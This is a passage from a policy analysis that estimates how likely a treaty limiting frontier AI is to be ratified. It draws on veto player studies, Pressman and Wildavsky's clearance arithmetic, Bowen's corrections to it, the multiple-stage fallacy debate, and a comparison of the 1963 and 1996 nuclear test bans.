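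Kiesow Cortez and Gutmann (2017), in *Domestic institutions and the ratification of international agreements*, found no clear effect of veto players on how many treaties democracies joined. They studied 99 democracies from 1975 to 2010, with 2,158 country-year observations, using a negative binomial model, a method for counts that vary widely. Each additional veto player reduced the expected number of new treaties by 0.3%, which is practically no change. Only one of four measures of political constraints had a negative association with new treaties, and it was weak. The number of actors whose approval the constitution required also made no detectable difference.

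Kiesow Cortez and Gutmann suggest that two motives for joining treaties may cancel each other out. A government with few domestic constraints may join to make its promises more credible. A government with many veto players has less need to, because they already make its commitments harder to reverse, but it may use a treaty to put pressure on opponents of reform at home. That tactic works only if the government can join without those opponents' consent, so it would be of little use for an AI treaty that the legislature had to approve.

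The competition for Senate time that Kelley and Pevehouse describe can cause delays that a list of vetoes does not capture. To test for it, they studied 352 multilateral treaties that the United States had signed, 320 of which presidents had sent to the Senate. They used survival models, which estimate how long an event takes to happen, and analysed the president's decision separately from the Senate's.

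Presidents took longer to send treaties to the Senate when their party held more seats in Congress. An increase of one standard deviation in the party's share of seats lengthened the wait by nearly 25 percent, or about a year. Veto player theory would predict the opposite, because a larger share for the president's party should bring the president and legislators closer in their preferences.

Treaties that required new domestic legislation took about 40 percent longer in the Senate. A cap on training runs would probably face this delay. A Foreign Relations Committee chair who was one standard deviation more conservative than average also lengthened the Senate stage by nearly 40 percent.

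### Why the findings differ

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies examine different stages. Mansfield and colleagues included countries that never began negotiations, so their results can reflect agreements that domestic opposition discouraged from the start. Haftel and Thompson looked only at signed treaties. American officials told them that the United States begins such negotiations only when it expects to succeed. If other governments are similarly selective, many of the treaties with the worst prospects never appear in the data, and veto players will seem less important after signature than they are overall. Some governments also sign mainly to send a signal, so veto players don't cause every delay.

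The subject of the treaty also matters. Trade agreements usually require changes in domestic law and expose particular industries to competition. Kiesow Cortez and Gutmann combined treaties of all kinds because their data did not distinguish between them, and many of these treaties probably required little change. On the AI scale, a player at 20 would accept a treaty at 12 but reject one at 40, yet both have the same weight in a count of treaties.

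Earlier research that Kiesow Cortez and Gutmann review only partly supports this explanation. Spilker and Koubi studied 220 environmental treaties and 162 states, and found that states were less likely to join a treaty when their legislatures had to approve it by a supermajority. But Ginsburg, who pooled treaties on all subjects, found that states with divided authority, such as federal states, joined more treaties.

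The choice of countries may also have hidden an effect, because a difference that is obvious between a dictatorship and a divided democracy may be hard to detect between two democracies. Mansfield and colleagues included dictatorships, many of which had almost no formal veto players. Kiesow Cortez and Gutmann studied only democracies, where constraints on the executive are more common and vary less. One index that both studies used averaged about 0.18 in the trade data and 0.41 among the democracies.

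None of the four studies measured how each veto player compared the proposed treaty with the status quo, although the theory depends on that comparison. Ganghof considers this a general weakness of such research. Analysts often have to infer politicians' preferences from their behaviour, and then use those preferences to explain the same behaviour. Ganghof also questions one of Tsebelis's tests, which found that governments with wider ideological divisions passed fewer labour laws. The relationship is not statistically significant if four unusual governments are excluded.

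A binding limit on frontier AI would resemble a trade agreement more than a routine treaty. It would require new domestic law and impose large costs on a few companies, so veto players would probably reduce its chances. The size of that reduction is much less certain, because a percentage estimated from pairs of trading partners may not apply to a security agreement among eight states.

For Design B, an analyst should begin with the eight governments and the two legislatures they do not control. If one of these ten is content with the status quo, the treaty must offer it something different or have a way to proceed without it. If all ten want a stricter limit, the analyst must still check whether the same text would satisfy them all and whether they would give it enough time.

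## Estimating the chance of success by multiplication

The simplest way to estimate an agreement's chance of success is to multiply together the chances of obtaining each clearance it needs. *Implementation* (1973), by the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky, made this method well known through its study of an American jobs programme that had money and broad support but achieved very little.

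### The jobs programme in Oakland

In 1965 the US Congress created the Economic Development Administration (EDA) to help places with persistent unemployment, and the agency chose to start in Oakland, California. Riots had broken out that year in Watts, a district of Los Angeles, and Wicker (1973), in a review of *Implementation*, recalls that Oakland had a reputation as the city most likely to have riots next. Oakland also had capable officials, a port known worldwide for handling containers, and detailed plans for public works.

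The EDA made $23 million available in 1966 and announced that the programme would produce 3,000 jobs. In one of the main projects, the Port of Oakland would build an aircraft maintenance hangar with federal money and lease it to an airline, World Airways. In return, the airline would hire unemployed residents, whom the programme would train. O'Toole (2011), in *The EDA in Oakland*, notes that local participants seemed favourable and conflict appeared minimal, yet almost nothing had happened on the ground after several years.

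The details took far longer to settle than the aims. World Airways refused any contract that would let the EDA reclaim its money if the airline hired too few of the intended people, and would agree only to submit a hiring plan. In 1968 the port estimated that the hangar would cost nearly $5 million more than expected and asked the EDA to pay. The EDA tried to use the request to get stronger hiring commitments, then turned it down in early 1969. Around the same time, the airline replaced its hiring plan with one that promised fewer jobs for minorities. The contracts for the hangar's architectural plans came only in mid-1971, five years after the EDA had announced the jobs.

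The training never started. It needed the approval of World Airways, units of two federal departments, California's employment department and the EDA. They reviewed and negotiated the plan for nearly two years, until the federal Department of Health, Education, and Welfare vetoed it in 1968.

By the end of 1971 the EDA had spent roughly $10 million, and the programme had created perhaps 100 jobs at most, about 3 percent of the goal. Few of them went to the long-term unemployed.

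Not everyone accepted this account. The EDA's representative in Oakland had described the programme as a major success in a 1968 book. Miernyk (1977), in *EDA and the Objectives of Regional Development Policy*, puts the spending at more than $26 million on 53 projects by the end of 1972. Oakland's mayor, John Reading, wrote to the *New York Times* that a port terminal and an industrial park had created more than 5,000 jobs, about 40 percent of them for minorities. Miernyk could not settle the dispute because the regular employment data covered five counties, with no separate figures for Oakland. The hangar and the training plan clearly went badly, but the programme as a whole may have done better than its reputation.

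Pressman and Wildavsky concluded that the causes of failure "were of a prosaic and everyday character". People had to keep agreements they had already made and obtain many more approvals. Miernyk adds that the EDA had chosen a very difficult target. Many of Oakland's unemployed young people had left school without basic skills, and an earlier federal programme for them had not been notably successful. With fewer approvals to obtain, the port might have built the hangar years earlier, but the airline might still have hired few of the people the programme was for.

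Pressman and Wildavsky counted 30 decision points in the programme's history to show how ordinary approvals could together lead to failure. Many of these points required several participants to agree, which made 70 clearances in all.

### From one clearance to seventy

The training plan needed at least five clearances. Suppose 100 such plans went before the same five bodies, and each body approved 90 percent of the plans it reviewed. On average, 90 plans would pass the first body, 81 the second, about 73 the third, 66 the fourth and 59 the fifth. Each step multiplies the number of remaining plans by 0.9, so the chance of getting all five approvals is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent.

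If *n* independent clearances each have probability *p* of success, the chance that all succeed is *p*ⁿ. Independence means that the outcome of one clearance doesn't change the chances of the others. Without it, the second factor must be the chance of the second clearance given that the first succeeded, which could be higher or lower than *p*.

The chance of success falls to 50% when *p*ⁿ = 0.5, which happens when the number of clearances, *n*, equals log 0.5 divided by log *p*.

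| Chance of each clearance | Chance that all 70 succeed | Clearances at which the chance falls to half |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 49% | about 69 |
| 95% | 2.8% | 13.5 |
| 90% | 0.06% | 6.6 |

If each participant in Oakland had been 99 percent likely to agree each time, the programme would have had about an even chance of getting everything it needed. At 95 percent its chance would have been one in 36, and at 90 percent about one in 1,600. Dividing 69 by the percentage chance of a refusal approximates the last column, giving about 14 clearances for a 5 percent chance and 7 for a 10 percent chance.

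When clearances have different chances of success, as they do in practice, the analyst can multiply the individual figures. The result is never higher than the lowest figure. If five of Design A's six clearances each have a 99 percent chance and the sixth, from a legislature, has a 50 percent chance, the accord's chance is about 48 percent.

Multiplying the average probability by itself, instead of multiplying the individual probabilities, overstates the chance of success unless all the clearances are equally likely. Suppose 18 of Design B's 20 clearances are certain and the other two each have a 50 percent chance. The average is 95 percent, and 0.95²⁰ is 36 percent, but the actual chance of success is 25 percent.

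### The chances of Designs A, B and C

The table applies the formula to the three illustrative designs. It includes a second version of Design B without the six legislatures that their governments control.

| Design | Clearances | At 90% each | At 95% each | At 99% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 53% | 74% | 94% |
| B | 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% |
| B after absorption | 14 | 23% | 49% | 87% |
| C | 60 | 0.2% | 5% | 55% |

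Design C at 99 percent has about the same chance of success as Design A at 90 percent, although it needs ten times as many clearances, because each clearance is a tenth as likely to be refused. Both designs would average 0.6 refusals. This average, the number of clearances multiplied by the chance of refusal at each one, is a good guide to an agreement's risk of failure. For Design B at 90 percent, the average is two refusals. Its negotiators could raise its chance of success to about 35 percent by halving either the number of clearances or the risk of refusal at each one.

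If each clearance has a 90 percent chance, absorption nearly doubles Design B's chance of success, from 12 to 23 percent, without any change to the treaty. If two of the six governments lost their majorities before ratification, the chance would fall to 19 percent. The chance of entry into force alone, leaving out the industry groups, would be 35 percent.

The choice of *p* matters even more than the count. For Design C, increasing *p* from 90 to 99 percent raises the chance of success from almost nothing to better than even, and analysts rarely have the evidence to choose between such figures. Suppose a government has approved all of the last 20 comparable treaties. That would happen 82 percent of the time if its true approval rate were 99 percent and 36 percent of the time if it were 95 percent, so the record fits both rates. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, found no empirical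 basis for the probabilities in Pressman and Wildavsky's model, and binding limits on frontier AI have no track record.

The table is therefore more useful for comparing designs than for forecasting, and even the comparison assumes that *p* is the same in every design. Because the United States and China are rivals, each clearance in Design A might have only a 70 percent chance, which would give the accord a 12 percent chance. Design B would probably include both countries, so it would face the same difficult clearances and several more. It could do better than Design A only if the wider membership made the two powers more willing to agree. That is possible, since each might accept a limit more readily if it also bound developers in other countries, who could otherwise catch up.

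### Approval that comes too late

Pressman and Wildavsky treated delay as a separate problem from refusal. Even if every participant is almost certain to agree, the agreement can arrive too late to be useful. Seventy consecutive clearances of three weeks each would take 210 weeks, or about four years, even if no one refused.

People who support a project may still have more pressing things to do. The EDA set up a special task force, mostly of young staff members, to speed up the Oakland projects. According to Miernyk, the agency's Washington staff apparently did not share the task force's urgency, and there is no evidence that the task force sped anything up.

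New decisions can also come up along the way. The port asked for another $5 million, which nobody had planned for, and the EDA took until the following year to answer. An AI treaty might face similar requests, for instance if inspections cost more than the parties had budgeted.

Governments can save a good deal of time by considering a treaty simultaneously, but the treaty still has to wait for the slowest of them. Suppose each clearance takes a year on average and has the same chance of arriving each week until it does. With 20 outstanding, the first arrives after about a twentieth of a year on average, the next after another nineteenth, and so on, until the last takes another full year. These waits add up to 3.6 years for Design B. The same calculation gives about 2.5 years for Design A and 4.7 for Design C.

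The formula can include delay if *p* is the chance that a clearance arrives before a deadline. Suppose all 20 of Design B's clearances will eventually arrive, and each has a 90 percent chance of arriving within three years. The chance that all 20 arrive within three years is then 12 percent, the same as if each approver had a 10 percent chance of refusing permanently.

A delay matters more when the subject of a treaty changes quickly, as AI does. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. It reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. The length was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026,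 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

Twenty months is also how long the EU took to ratify the Council of Europe's convention after signing it. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and the length of the tasks a model can complete doesn't directly measure how dangerous it is. But if negotiators wrote specific tests into a treaty, the models in use when it took effect could be very different from the ones they had in mind.

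A compute threshold has the same problem. The United States takes about four years on average to ratify a multilateral treaty after signing it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that continued, it would fall 81-fold in four years. A developer could then use about 1.2 × 10²² operations to match the capability that a run at the MIRI draft's upper limit of 10²⁴ would have had at signature. That is only slightly above the draft's threshold for requiring approval, which is 10²² unless revised in the meantime.

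### What the calculation assumes

Multiplying one probability by itself is only correct under several conditions:

- **The clearances are independent.** If one government's approval encourages others to approve, the true chance is higher than the formula gives.
- **Each approver decides once, and a refusal is final.** In practice a government can often return with a new proposal or wait for a better moment.
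- **Every clearance is necessary.** The formula makes no allowance for substitutes, or for a treaty that can enter into force without some of its signatories.
- **The proposal stays the same.** World Airways replaced its hiring plan with a weaker one, and negotiators may likewise win over a reluctant government by weakening the treaty. This raises the chance of approval but may leave less worth approving.

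Many federal programmes work, even though the subtitle of *Implementation* calls it "Amazing That Federal Programs Work At All". Some of them must have needed dozens of approvals. If each clearance had a 95 percent chance, a programme that needed 70 would almost never get them all. So either approvals are usually much closer to certain than that, or at least one of these conditions often fails in a way that makes success more likely.

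## Correcting the estimate for linked decisions and second attempts

In 1982 Elinor Bowen replied to Pressman and Wildavsky that their calculation, which only multiplied probabilities, left out most of probability theory. Bowen added the rule for the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, and the rule for events that affect one another. These rules made programmes that need many clearances look much more likely to work. Bowen also used them to recommend four tactics: persistence, packaging clearances together, starting a bandwagon and reducing the policy.

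### Four tactics and their arithmetic

Persistence means asking again after a refusal. If an approver agrees 90 percent of the time and the second attempt is independent of the first, both attempts fail 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so the clearance has a 99 percent chance. In general, *k* independent attempts succeed with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, where *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Allowing two attempts at every clearance raises Design B's chance of obtaining them all from 12 to 82 percent. It would have raised the chance of obtaining all 70 of Oakland's clearances from 0.06 to 49 percent.

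Second attempts take time. Design B would still have an 88 percent chance of at least one refusal in the first round, and about 85 percent of its successes would involve going back to a party that had refused. If that party is a parliament, the second vote may have to wait for an election.

Packaging puts several decisions to an approver at once. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would first agree to the treaty and later to a Director-General and a budget. If the treaty itself named the first Director-General and fixed the first budget, four of the ten clearances would no longer be separate decisions. If each clearance has a 90 percent chance, the overall chance of success would rise from 35 to 53 percent. Congress similarly approves a trade agreement and the necessary changes to American law in a single bill.

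A package can also fail because of one item in it. If three independent decisions each have a 90 percent chance of success, all three will succeed about 73 percent of the time, so combining them helps only if the package has a better than 73 percent chance.

A bandwagon forms when each approval makes the next more likely. The calculation then needs conditional probabilities, the chance of each clearance given that the earlier ones have succeeded. Suppose every approval cuts the next approver's chance of refusing by a tenth. The first approver in Design B refuses 10 percent of the time, the second 9 percent and the twentieth only 1.4 percent, and the chance that all 20 agree is about 40 percent. Negotiators who expect a bandwagon should go to likely supporters first, so that reluctant governments face a long list of approvals. But they may spend years collecting easy approvals before they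 discover that an essential government will never agree.

The fourth tactic is to propose a weaker treaty. If this raises the chance of each clearance in Design B from 90 to 95 percent, the chance of overall success triples, from 12 to 36 percent. On these figures, the weaker treaty is the better choice if it would remove more than about a third of the danger that the original would remove.

Hupe (2011), in *The thesis of incongruent implementation*, observes that researchers had hardly investigated Pressman and Wildavsky's view further since Bowen's critique, although policy makers still commonly held it. The arithmetic of the four tactics is sound, but it is much less clear how well they work on real approvers.

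### Opponents who will not change their minds

The increase from 90 to 99 percent assumes that the second attempt's outcome is independent of the first. Suppose instead that 10 percent of approvers are firm opponents and the rest always agree. Asking again then changes no one's answer, so each clearance stays at 90 percent and Design B stays at 12 percent, however many times its negotiators try.

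Most sets of approvers probably lie somewhere between these cases. If half of all first refusals come from firm opponents, a second attempt after a refusal succeeds a little less than half the time. Allowing two attempts at each clearance then raises Design B's chance of success to 34 percent, and unlimited attempts would raise it to at most 36 percent. Nearly all the benefit comes from the second attempt because an approver who has refused twice is 95 percent likely to be a firm opponent.

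Referendums on European treaties offer examples of both kinds. Danish voters narrowly rejected the Maastricht Treaty in 1992. They approved it the following year, after the other member states had granted Denmark exemptions in areas including the single currency and defence, so the second attempt combined persistence with a reduced policy. In Norway, 53.5 percent of voters opposed joining the European Community in 1972, and 52.2 percent opposed joining the European Union in 1994.

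An analyst who counts on a second attempt should be able to say what will have changed by then. A new government, a different text or a serious AI incident might make the second decision nearly independent of the first, but putting the same text to the same senators a year later probably would not.

### A shared political climate

Approvals can also be correlated even if no approver influences another. For instance, relations between the United States and China could affect every clearance in both countries and many elsewhere.

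Suppose there is an 80 percent chance of a favourable political climate, in which each clearance has a 99 percent chance, and a 20 percent chance of a hostile one, in which each has a 54 percent chance. Each clearance still has a 90 percent chance overall, because 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.54 = 0.90. But Design B's chance of getting all 20 rises from 12 percent to about 65 percent, because it is 82 percent in a favourable climate and practically zero in a hostile one.

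Design B averages two refusals whether or not the climate links the decisions. When the decisions are independent, nearly every possible future contains at least one refusal. When the climate links them, a future with a hostile climate has about nine refusals and one with a favourable climate usually has none. One refusal is enough to stop the treaty, so the other eight make no difference.

The forecast now depends mostly on the climate. If the chance of a favourable climate were 40 percent instead of 80, Design B's chance would fall to about 33 percent, even with no change in any of the eight countries' procedures. Second attempts also help less than before. If the climate stays the same throughout, two tries at each clearance raise Design B's chance from 65 percent to only 80 percent, because a hostile climate still produces too many refusals to overcome.

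### Bounds when the links are unknown

Analysts often won't know how closely the decisions are linked, but the individual probabilities still limit the accord's chance of success. Design A needs six clearances, each with a 90 percent chance of being granted. At best, all six refusals would fall in the same 10 percent of possible futures, and the accord would succeed in the other 90 percent. At worst, no two refusals would fall in the same future, so the accord would fail in 60 percent of futures and succeed in 40 percent.

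If each of *n* clearances has probability *p*, the chance that all succeed is at most *p* and at least 1 − *n*(1 − *p*), or zero if that is negative. Design B has 20 clearances at 90 percent each, so its chance of success could be anywhere from 0 to 90 percent. It would be 0 if at least one clearance were refused in every possible case.

The worst case requires approvals to work against each other, which can happen when two approvers want opposite things. If the US Senate would accept only a text with intrusive inspections, and China's leaders only a text without them, any change that makes one approval more likely makes the other less likely. An analyst who is confident that earlier approvals never reduce the chance of later ones can raise the bottom of the range to the figure for independent decisions.

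The table shows how much each assumption contributes when every clearance has an average chance of 90 percent.

| Assumption about the links | Design A | Design B | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40–90% | 0–90% | 0–90% |
| Earlier approvals never make later ones less likely | 53–90% | 12–90% | 0.2–90% |
| Decisions are independent | 53% | 12% | 0.2% |
| A shared climate, with an 80 percent chance of being favourable | 76% | 65% | 44% |

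### Signatures as signals

There is some evidence that treaty approvals are linked. In *Signaling by Signature*, Hugh-Jones, Milewicz and Ward (2016) formally model a domestic veto player who must decide on a treaty without knowing how important its subject is. Public signatures from several well-informed governments suggest that the problem is serious and may persuade the veto player to ratify. The researchers tested the model on 126 international environmental agreements and found that treaties were more likely to be ratified when their signatories included countries with a high level of knowledge, either in general or about the issue.

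Signing also seems to affect ratification within a country. *Signing as Signalling in International Environmental Agreements* (Nazarova, Di Maria and Lazarova, 2024) used data on 52 agreements and 203 countries from 1975 to 2017 and found that a signature by the executive significantly increased the probability of ratification, contrary to the usual view that signing makes little difference.

It is hard to know how much of this is persuasion. Governments tend to sign treaties they already expect to ratify, and widespread alarm about a pollutant could produce both the well-informed signatures and the later ratifications. The distinction hardly matters for a forecast, because an early signature is a good sign either way, but it matters a great deal for negotiators. If early signatures influence other governments, negotiators should work hard to win over well-informed governments early. If shared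 alarm explains both, securing those signatures early would not make later ratifications more likely.

The governments best informed about AI are probably those that test frontier models themselves, such as Britain and the United States. Whether they sign a treaty might influence legislators elsewhere. A legislator who sees that neither has signed could reasonably wonder what flaws they know about.

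### How refusals spread

In the shared-climate example, a first approval raises the chance of a second only slightly, from 90 to 94 percent. A first refusal lowers the chance that the next decision is an approval to 58 percent, because refusals are rare in a favourable climate and so a refusal suggests a hostile one.

One refusal can also directly cause others. If China rejected a limit on training runs, members of Congress who supported the limit would have to explain why American developers should stop while their main rivals carried on. A treaty can reduce this problem by binding no country until enough have joined. Without such a clause, negotiators making a second attempt may have to reverse several refusals instead of the original one.

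Whether clustered refusals help or hurt an agreement depends on how many refusals it can withstand. Suppose a treaty among eight states takes effect once any five have ratified, and each state has a 90 percent chance of ratifying. If the states decide independently, the treaty enters into force 99.5 percent of the time. Under the same favourable and hostile climates as before, that figure falls to 89 percent, and the risk of failure rises from about 0.5 to 11 percent. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence will be too pessimistic about a treaty that needs every state and too optimistic about one that can take effect without a few of them.

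### Where the probabilities come from

All these corrections still start from an assumed 90 percent. Bowen had relaxed the assumption of independence in Pressman and Wildavsky's model, and Alexander's 1989 reexamination of the model raised objections that went further. Alexander found that the supposed proof that federal programmes should almost never succeed depended on the model's assumptions and computations, and that the model fitted only one special case of how organisations carry out policies.

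As Alexander also pointed out, the probabilities have no empirical basis, which is as much a problem for Bowen's optimism as for the original pessimism. Nobody has measured the 90 percent figure for either a first or a second attempt, so the 99 percent figure derived from it has no better basis.

Alexander suggests that successful implementation may even require organisations to depend on one another. If a country that makes AI chips and a country that trains frontier models each need something from the other, both have a reason to agree, and a treaty that included both could be easier to conclude than a treaty with either alone. A count of clearances leaves out this effect because it treats each additional participant as one more chance of refusal.

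Treaty records can give rough values for *p*. Nearly 80 percent of the investment treaties that Haftel and Thompson studied had entered into force. Each needed two ratifications, which implies a chance of about 89 percent per country if the two decisions were independent. The United States eventually ratifies about three quarters of the multilateral treaties it signs. Both figures are probably too high for a cap on AI development, because they cover only treaties that governments had already chosen to sign, and many of those treaties asked for less than such a cap would.

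A better reference class would contain treaties with similar demands. Spilker and Koubi's *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles* examines whether states avoid ratifying environmental treaties that have precise obligations, strong monitoring and enforcement, and dispute settlement procedures. Such data could give separate ratification rates for strict and lenient treaties, although even the strictest environmental treaty is an imperfect guide to an AI agreement.

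### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some critics distrust the method of dividing an event into steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, calls its misuse the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which a forecaster lists the stages an outcome must pass through, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a very small number. The main example is an August 2015 forecast by Nate Silver, the statistician who founded the website FiveThirtyEight. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. At 50 percent for each stage, Trump's chance of winning it was about 2 percent.

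When Yudkowsky wrote about the forecast in early 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance that Trump would pass the last two, but prices on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, implied 74 percent. Trump later won the nomination.

Yudkowsky blames three mistakes for most bad estimates of this kind. Forecasters estimate the later stages without imagining a world in which all the earlier ones have succeeded. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. And they prefer moderate probabilities, so they can make any outcome look unlikely by listing enough stages, which someone who already doubts the outcome will be tempted to do.

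The first mistake is hard to avoid even for people who know about it. If the US Senate and China's leaders had both approved a strict limit on frontier AI, something remarkable would probably have happened beforehand, perhaps a frightening accident. The remaining governments would have lived through it too. But an analyst estimating in 2026 whether those governments would approve will tend to picture them as they are now. In the shared-climate example, the eleventh clearance has a 99 percent chance once ten have succeeded, and an analyst who left it at 90 percent would be making the first mistake Yudkowsky describes.

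The third can arise just from making the list more detailed. Suppose an analyst divides each of Design B's eight legislative clearances into a committee stage and a full vote, and gives every entry 90 percent as before. The list grows from 20 entries to 28 and the chance of success falls from 12 to 5 percent, although nothing about the treaty has changed. If the original 90 percent was right, each committee stage and each full vote should get about 95 percent.

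Silver explained the error differently, admitting in May 2016 that the early odds were educated guesses, not the output of a statistical model, and that FiveThirtyEight had been too slow to change its mind, according to Grindley's *Not Even Nate Silver Got Donald Trump Right*. A post on the discussion site MetaFilter, *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), quotes Silver's view that 10 or 15 percent would have been "entirely appropriate". Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agrees that the lack of a real model was a mistake and adds that the data had long pointed towards Trump.

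A 70 percent chance of passing each of six stages gives a 12 percent chance of passing them all, which is within the range that Silver later preferred. The same six stages could therefore have produced a defensible forecast if the probabilities had been somewhat higher. Events with a 12 percent chance do happen, so one surprising nomination is weak evidence against a method.

The software engineer Jeff Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's estimate for cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them, an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that every probability in it was already conditional on the earlier steps going well, and that no other route to revival seemed likely enough to matter. But Kaufman conceded that it is very hard to imagine several surprises and fully absorb what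 they imply, and considered this a reason to take such predictions less seriously. The first version of the estimate also had so many categories for "other" problems that together they implied a 75 percent chance of failure, which Kaufman later corrected.

Kaufman argues more broadly that people who guess at a large, uncertain outcome have little to go on, and that listing the steps makes them think about what could go wrong. Businesses routinely predict what share of potential customers will buy by estimating each step separately, and Kaufman says this works much better than guessing the total. Someone who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. The remark comes from a Facebook discussion of Kaufman's post, which a commenter quoted under Yudkowsky's post. These are favourable reports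 from practitioners rather than a systematic test. A business can also correct its estimates because thousands of customers go through its sales process, but nobody will be able to correct estimates for a treaty on frontier AI that way.

Yudkowsky and Kaufman disagree less than the word "fallacy" suggests, because multiplying properly conditional probabilities is mathematically correct. Yudkowsky doubts that people can estimate those probabilities well enough, while Kaufman thinks trying is still better than the alternatives. Kaufman's argument is stronger for treaties, because many of the clearances are legal requirements that a forecaster did not invent. Yudkowsky's warning applies most to the probabilities assigned to those requirements.

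### Giving a range

With so much uncertainty about the inputs, a single figure is misleading. The economist Charles Manski points out that researchers can instead state several assumptions, some more credible than others, and show what follows from each. They seldom do, in Manski's view, because the public rewards simple analyses that lead to unequivocal recommendations. An analyst of an AI treaty could proceed as follows:

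1. Choose the outcome and a deadline, and list the clearances that remain after absorption.
2. Identify events that could sway many approvers at once, and estimate how likely a favourable climate is.
3. Within each climate, estimate every clearance on the assumption that all the earlier ones have succeeded. Ignore anything that the climate already explains, or the same link will count twice.
4. Work out how many second attempts fit before the deadline and what would be different by then. Treat firm refusals as final.
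5. Split one clearance into two and recalculate. If the result changes, the probabilities need revising.
6. Repeat the calculation with other plausible assumptions, and report the lowest and highest results along with the assumptions that produced them.

Design B after absorption requires 14 clearances, with an average chance of 90 percent each. If the decisions are independent and refusals are final, the chance of obtaining all 14 is 23 percent. Allowing one second attempt at each clearance, with half of the first refusals firm, raises it to 47 percent. With the shared climate and no second attempts, it is about 70 percent. If the average is actually 80 percent, and the decisions are independent and final, the chance falls to 4 percent.

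A range of 4 to 70 percent is too wide to be a useful forecast, but it helps negotiators see which facts are worth finding out. The difference between 23 and 70 percent comes entirely from how the decisions are linked, so studying the politics that the eight governments share may be more useful than refining the estimate for any one parliament. Some comparisons also hold despite the uncertainty. For example, Design A has better odds than Design B whether the decisions are independent or share a political climate, provided that each of its clearances is as likely as each of Design B's.

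## Checking the estimate against arms control treaties

Past treaties can show where these calculations go wrong. Arms control is probably the closest match for a limit on frontier AI, because governments have to give up something that could make them stronger, and each suspects that the others will cheat. Two bans on nuclear tests are useful to compare because they cover the same activity and involve many of the same governments, but one needed three ratifications to take effect and the other needs 44.

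### Two bans on nuclear tests

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. It prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, but allows them underground. Only those three states had to ratify it, and it entered into force on 10 October, 66 days after signature.

By 1963, few independent bodies could have blocked the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The British government controlled its parliament, and the Soviet legislature did not vote against the party leadership, so neither legislature counts as a separate clearance. That leaves the American, British and Soviet governments and the US Senate, which consented by 80 votes to 19.

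But the 66 days don't include the hardest part, the negotiations, which the three governments had held on and off since 1955. They disagreed mainly about how to detect secret underground tests. The Americans and the British wanted inspections on Soviet territory, which the Soviet government regarded as espionage. In 1963 they gave up on banning underground tests and banned the rest, a tactic Bowen called reducing the policy. President Kennedy also had to reassure American military chiefs, partly by promising a vigorous programme of underground testing.

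The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits underground explosions too. It opened for signature on 24 September 1996 and will enter into force 180 days after all 44 states on a list have ratified it. Thirty years later, it is still not in force. *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), a release from CTBTO, the body preparing for the treaty's entry into force, announced the 179th ratification in July 2026. But Tonga is not on the list, and only 35 of the 44 listed states have ratified the treaty.

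Nine listed states are missing:

- China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but not ratified.
- India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.

The treaty received 48 votes in the US Senate in October 1999, 19 short of the 67 it needed, and no president has asked the Senate to vote again. Russia ratified in June 2000 but withdrew its ratification on 3 November 2023, according to the *Draft Final Declaration and Measures to Promote the Entry into Force* (2025), which the treaty's supporters prepared for a conference at the United Nations. President Putin had pointed out that the United States never ratified. The calculations so far have treated approvals as permanent, but Russia's withdrawal shows that an actor can revoke its approval before the others have given theirs.

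### Why the negotiators named 44 states

The 44 are the states that had nuclear power or research reactors when they took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the text. Britain, China and Russia pressed hardest for a rule of this kind. They did not want to give up testing while India, Israel and Pakistan remained free to test, and Pakistan would not commit without India. A list based on reactors covered all three countries without singling them out.

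The rule also suited any government in no hurry to stop testing. It could support the ban in public, insist on a condition it expected others not to meet, and keep its freedom to test. This motive is hard to tell from a sincere wish to include everyone, and the later records of the three main advocates don't settle the matter. Britain ratified in 1998, Russia ratified and later withdrew its ratification, and China has never ratified.

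India objected strongly to the rule. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, India considered it unprecedented and contrary to customary international law. India also wanted the nuclear powers to accept a deadline for eliminating their weapons. It therefore refused to join a consensus on the text, although an overwhelming majority of the Conference's members were ready to support it.

According to *30 years later* (2026), an article from IPPNW, a doctors' movement against nuclear weapons, the Conference had until then normally adopted the disarmament treaties it negotiated. This time Australia took an identical text to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3.

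The Assembly's vote let the negotiators adopt the treaty without India's clearance. But India was also one of the 44 states that had to ratify the treaty before it could enter into force, so it still had a veto at that stage. An analyst who stopped counting India after the vote would have missed this second clearance.

### How much the ratification rule explains

If each ratification has a 90 percent chance, the simple formula gives the partial ban a 73 percent chance of getting all three it needed and the comprehensive ban about a 1 percent chance of getting all 44. The partial ban entered into force and the comprehensive ban did not, as the formula would suggest.

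The pattern of refusals suggests another explanation. All nine nuclear-armed states are on the list of 44, and only Britain and France have ratified. Of the other 35 states, only Egypt and Iran have not ratified. If every state were equally likely to refuse, the refusals would be scattered across the list, but they come almost entirely from the states with the most to lose. A shorter list would therefore have helped only if it left those states out. Even the 1963 rule would have failed, because one of its three named states, the United States, has never ratified the comprehensive ban.

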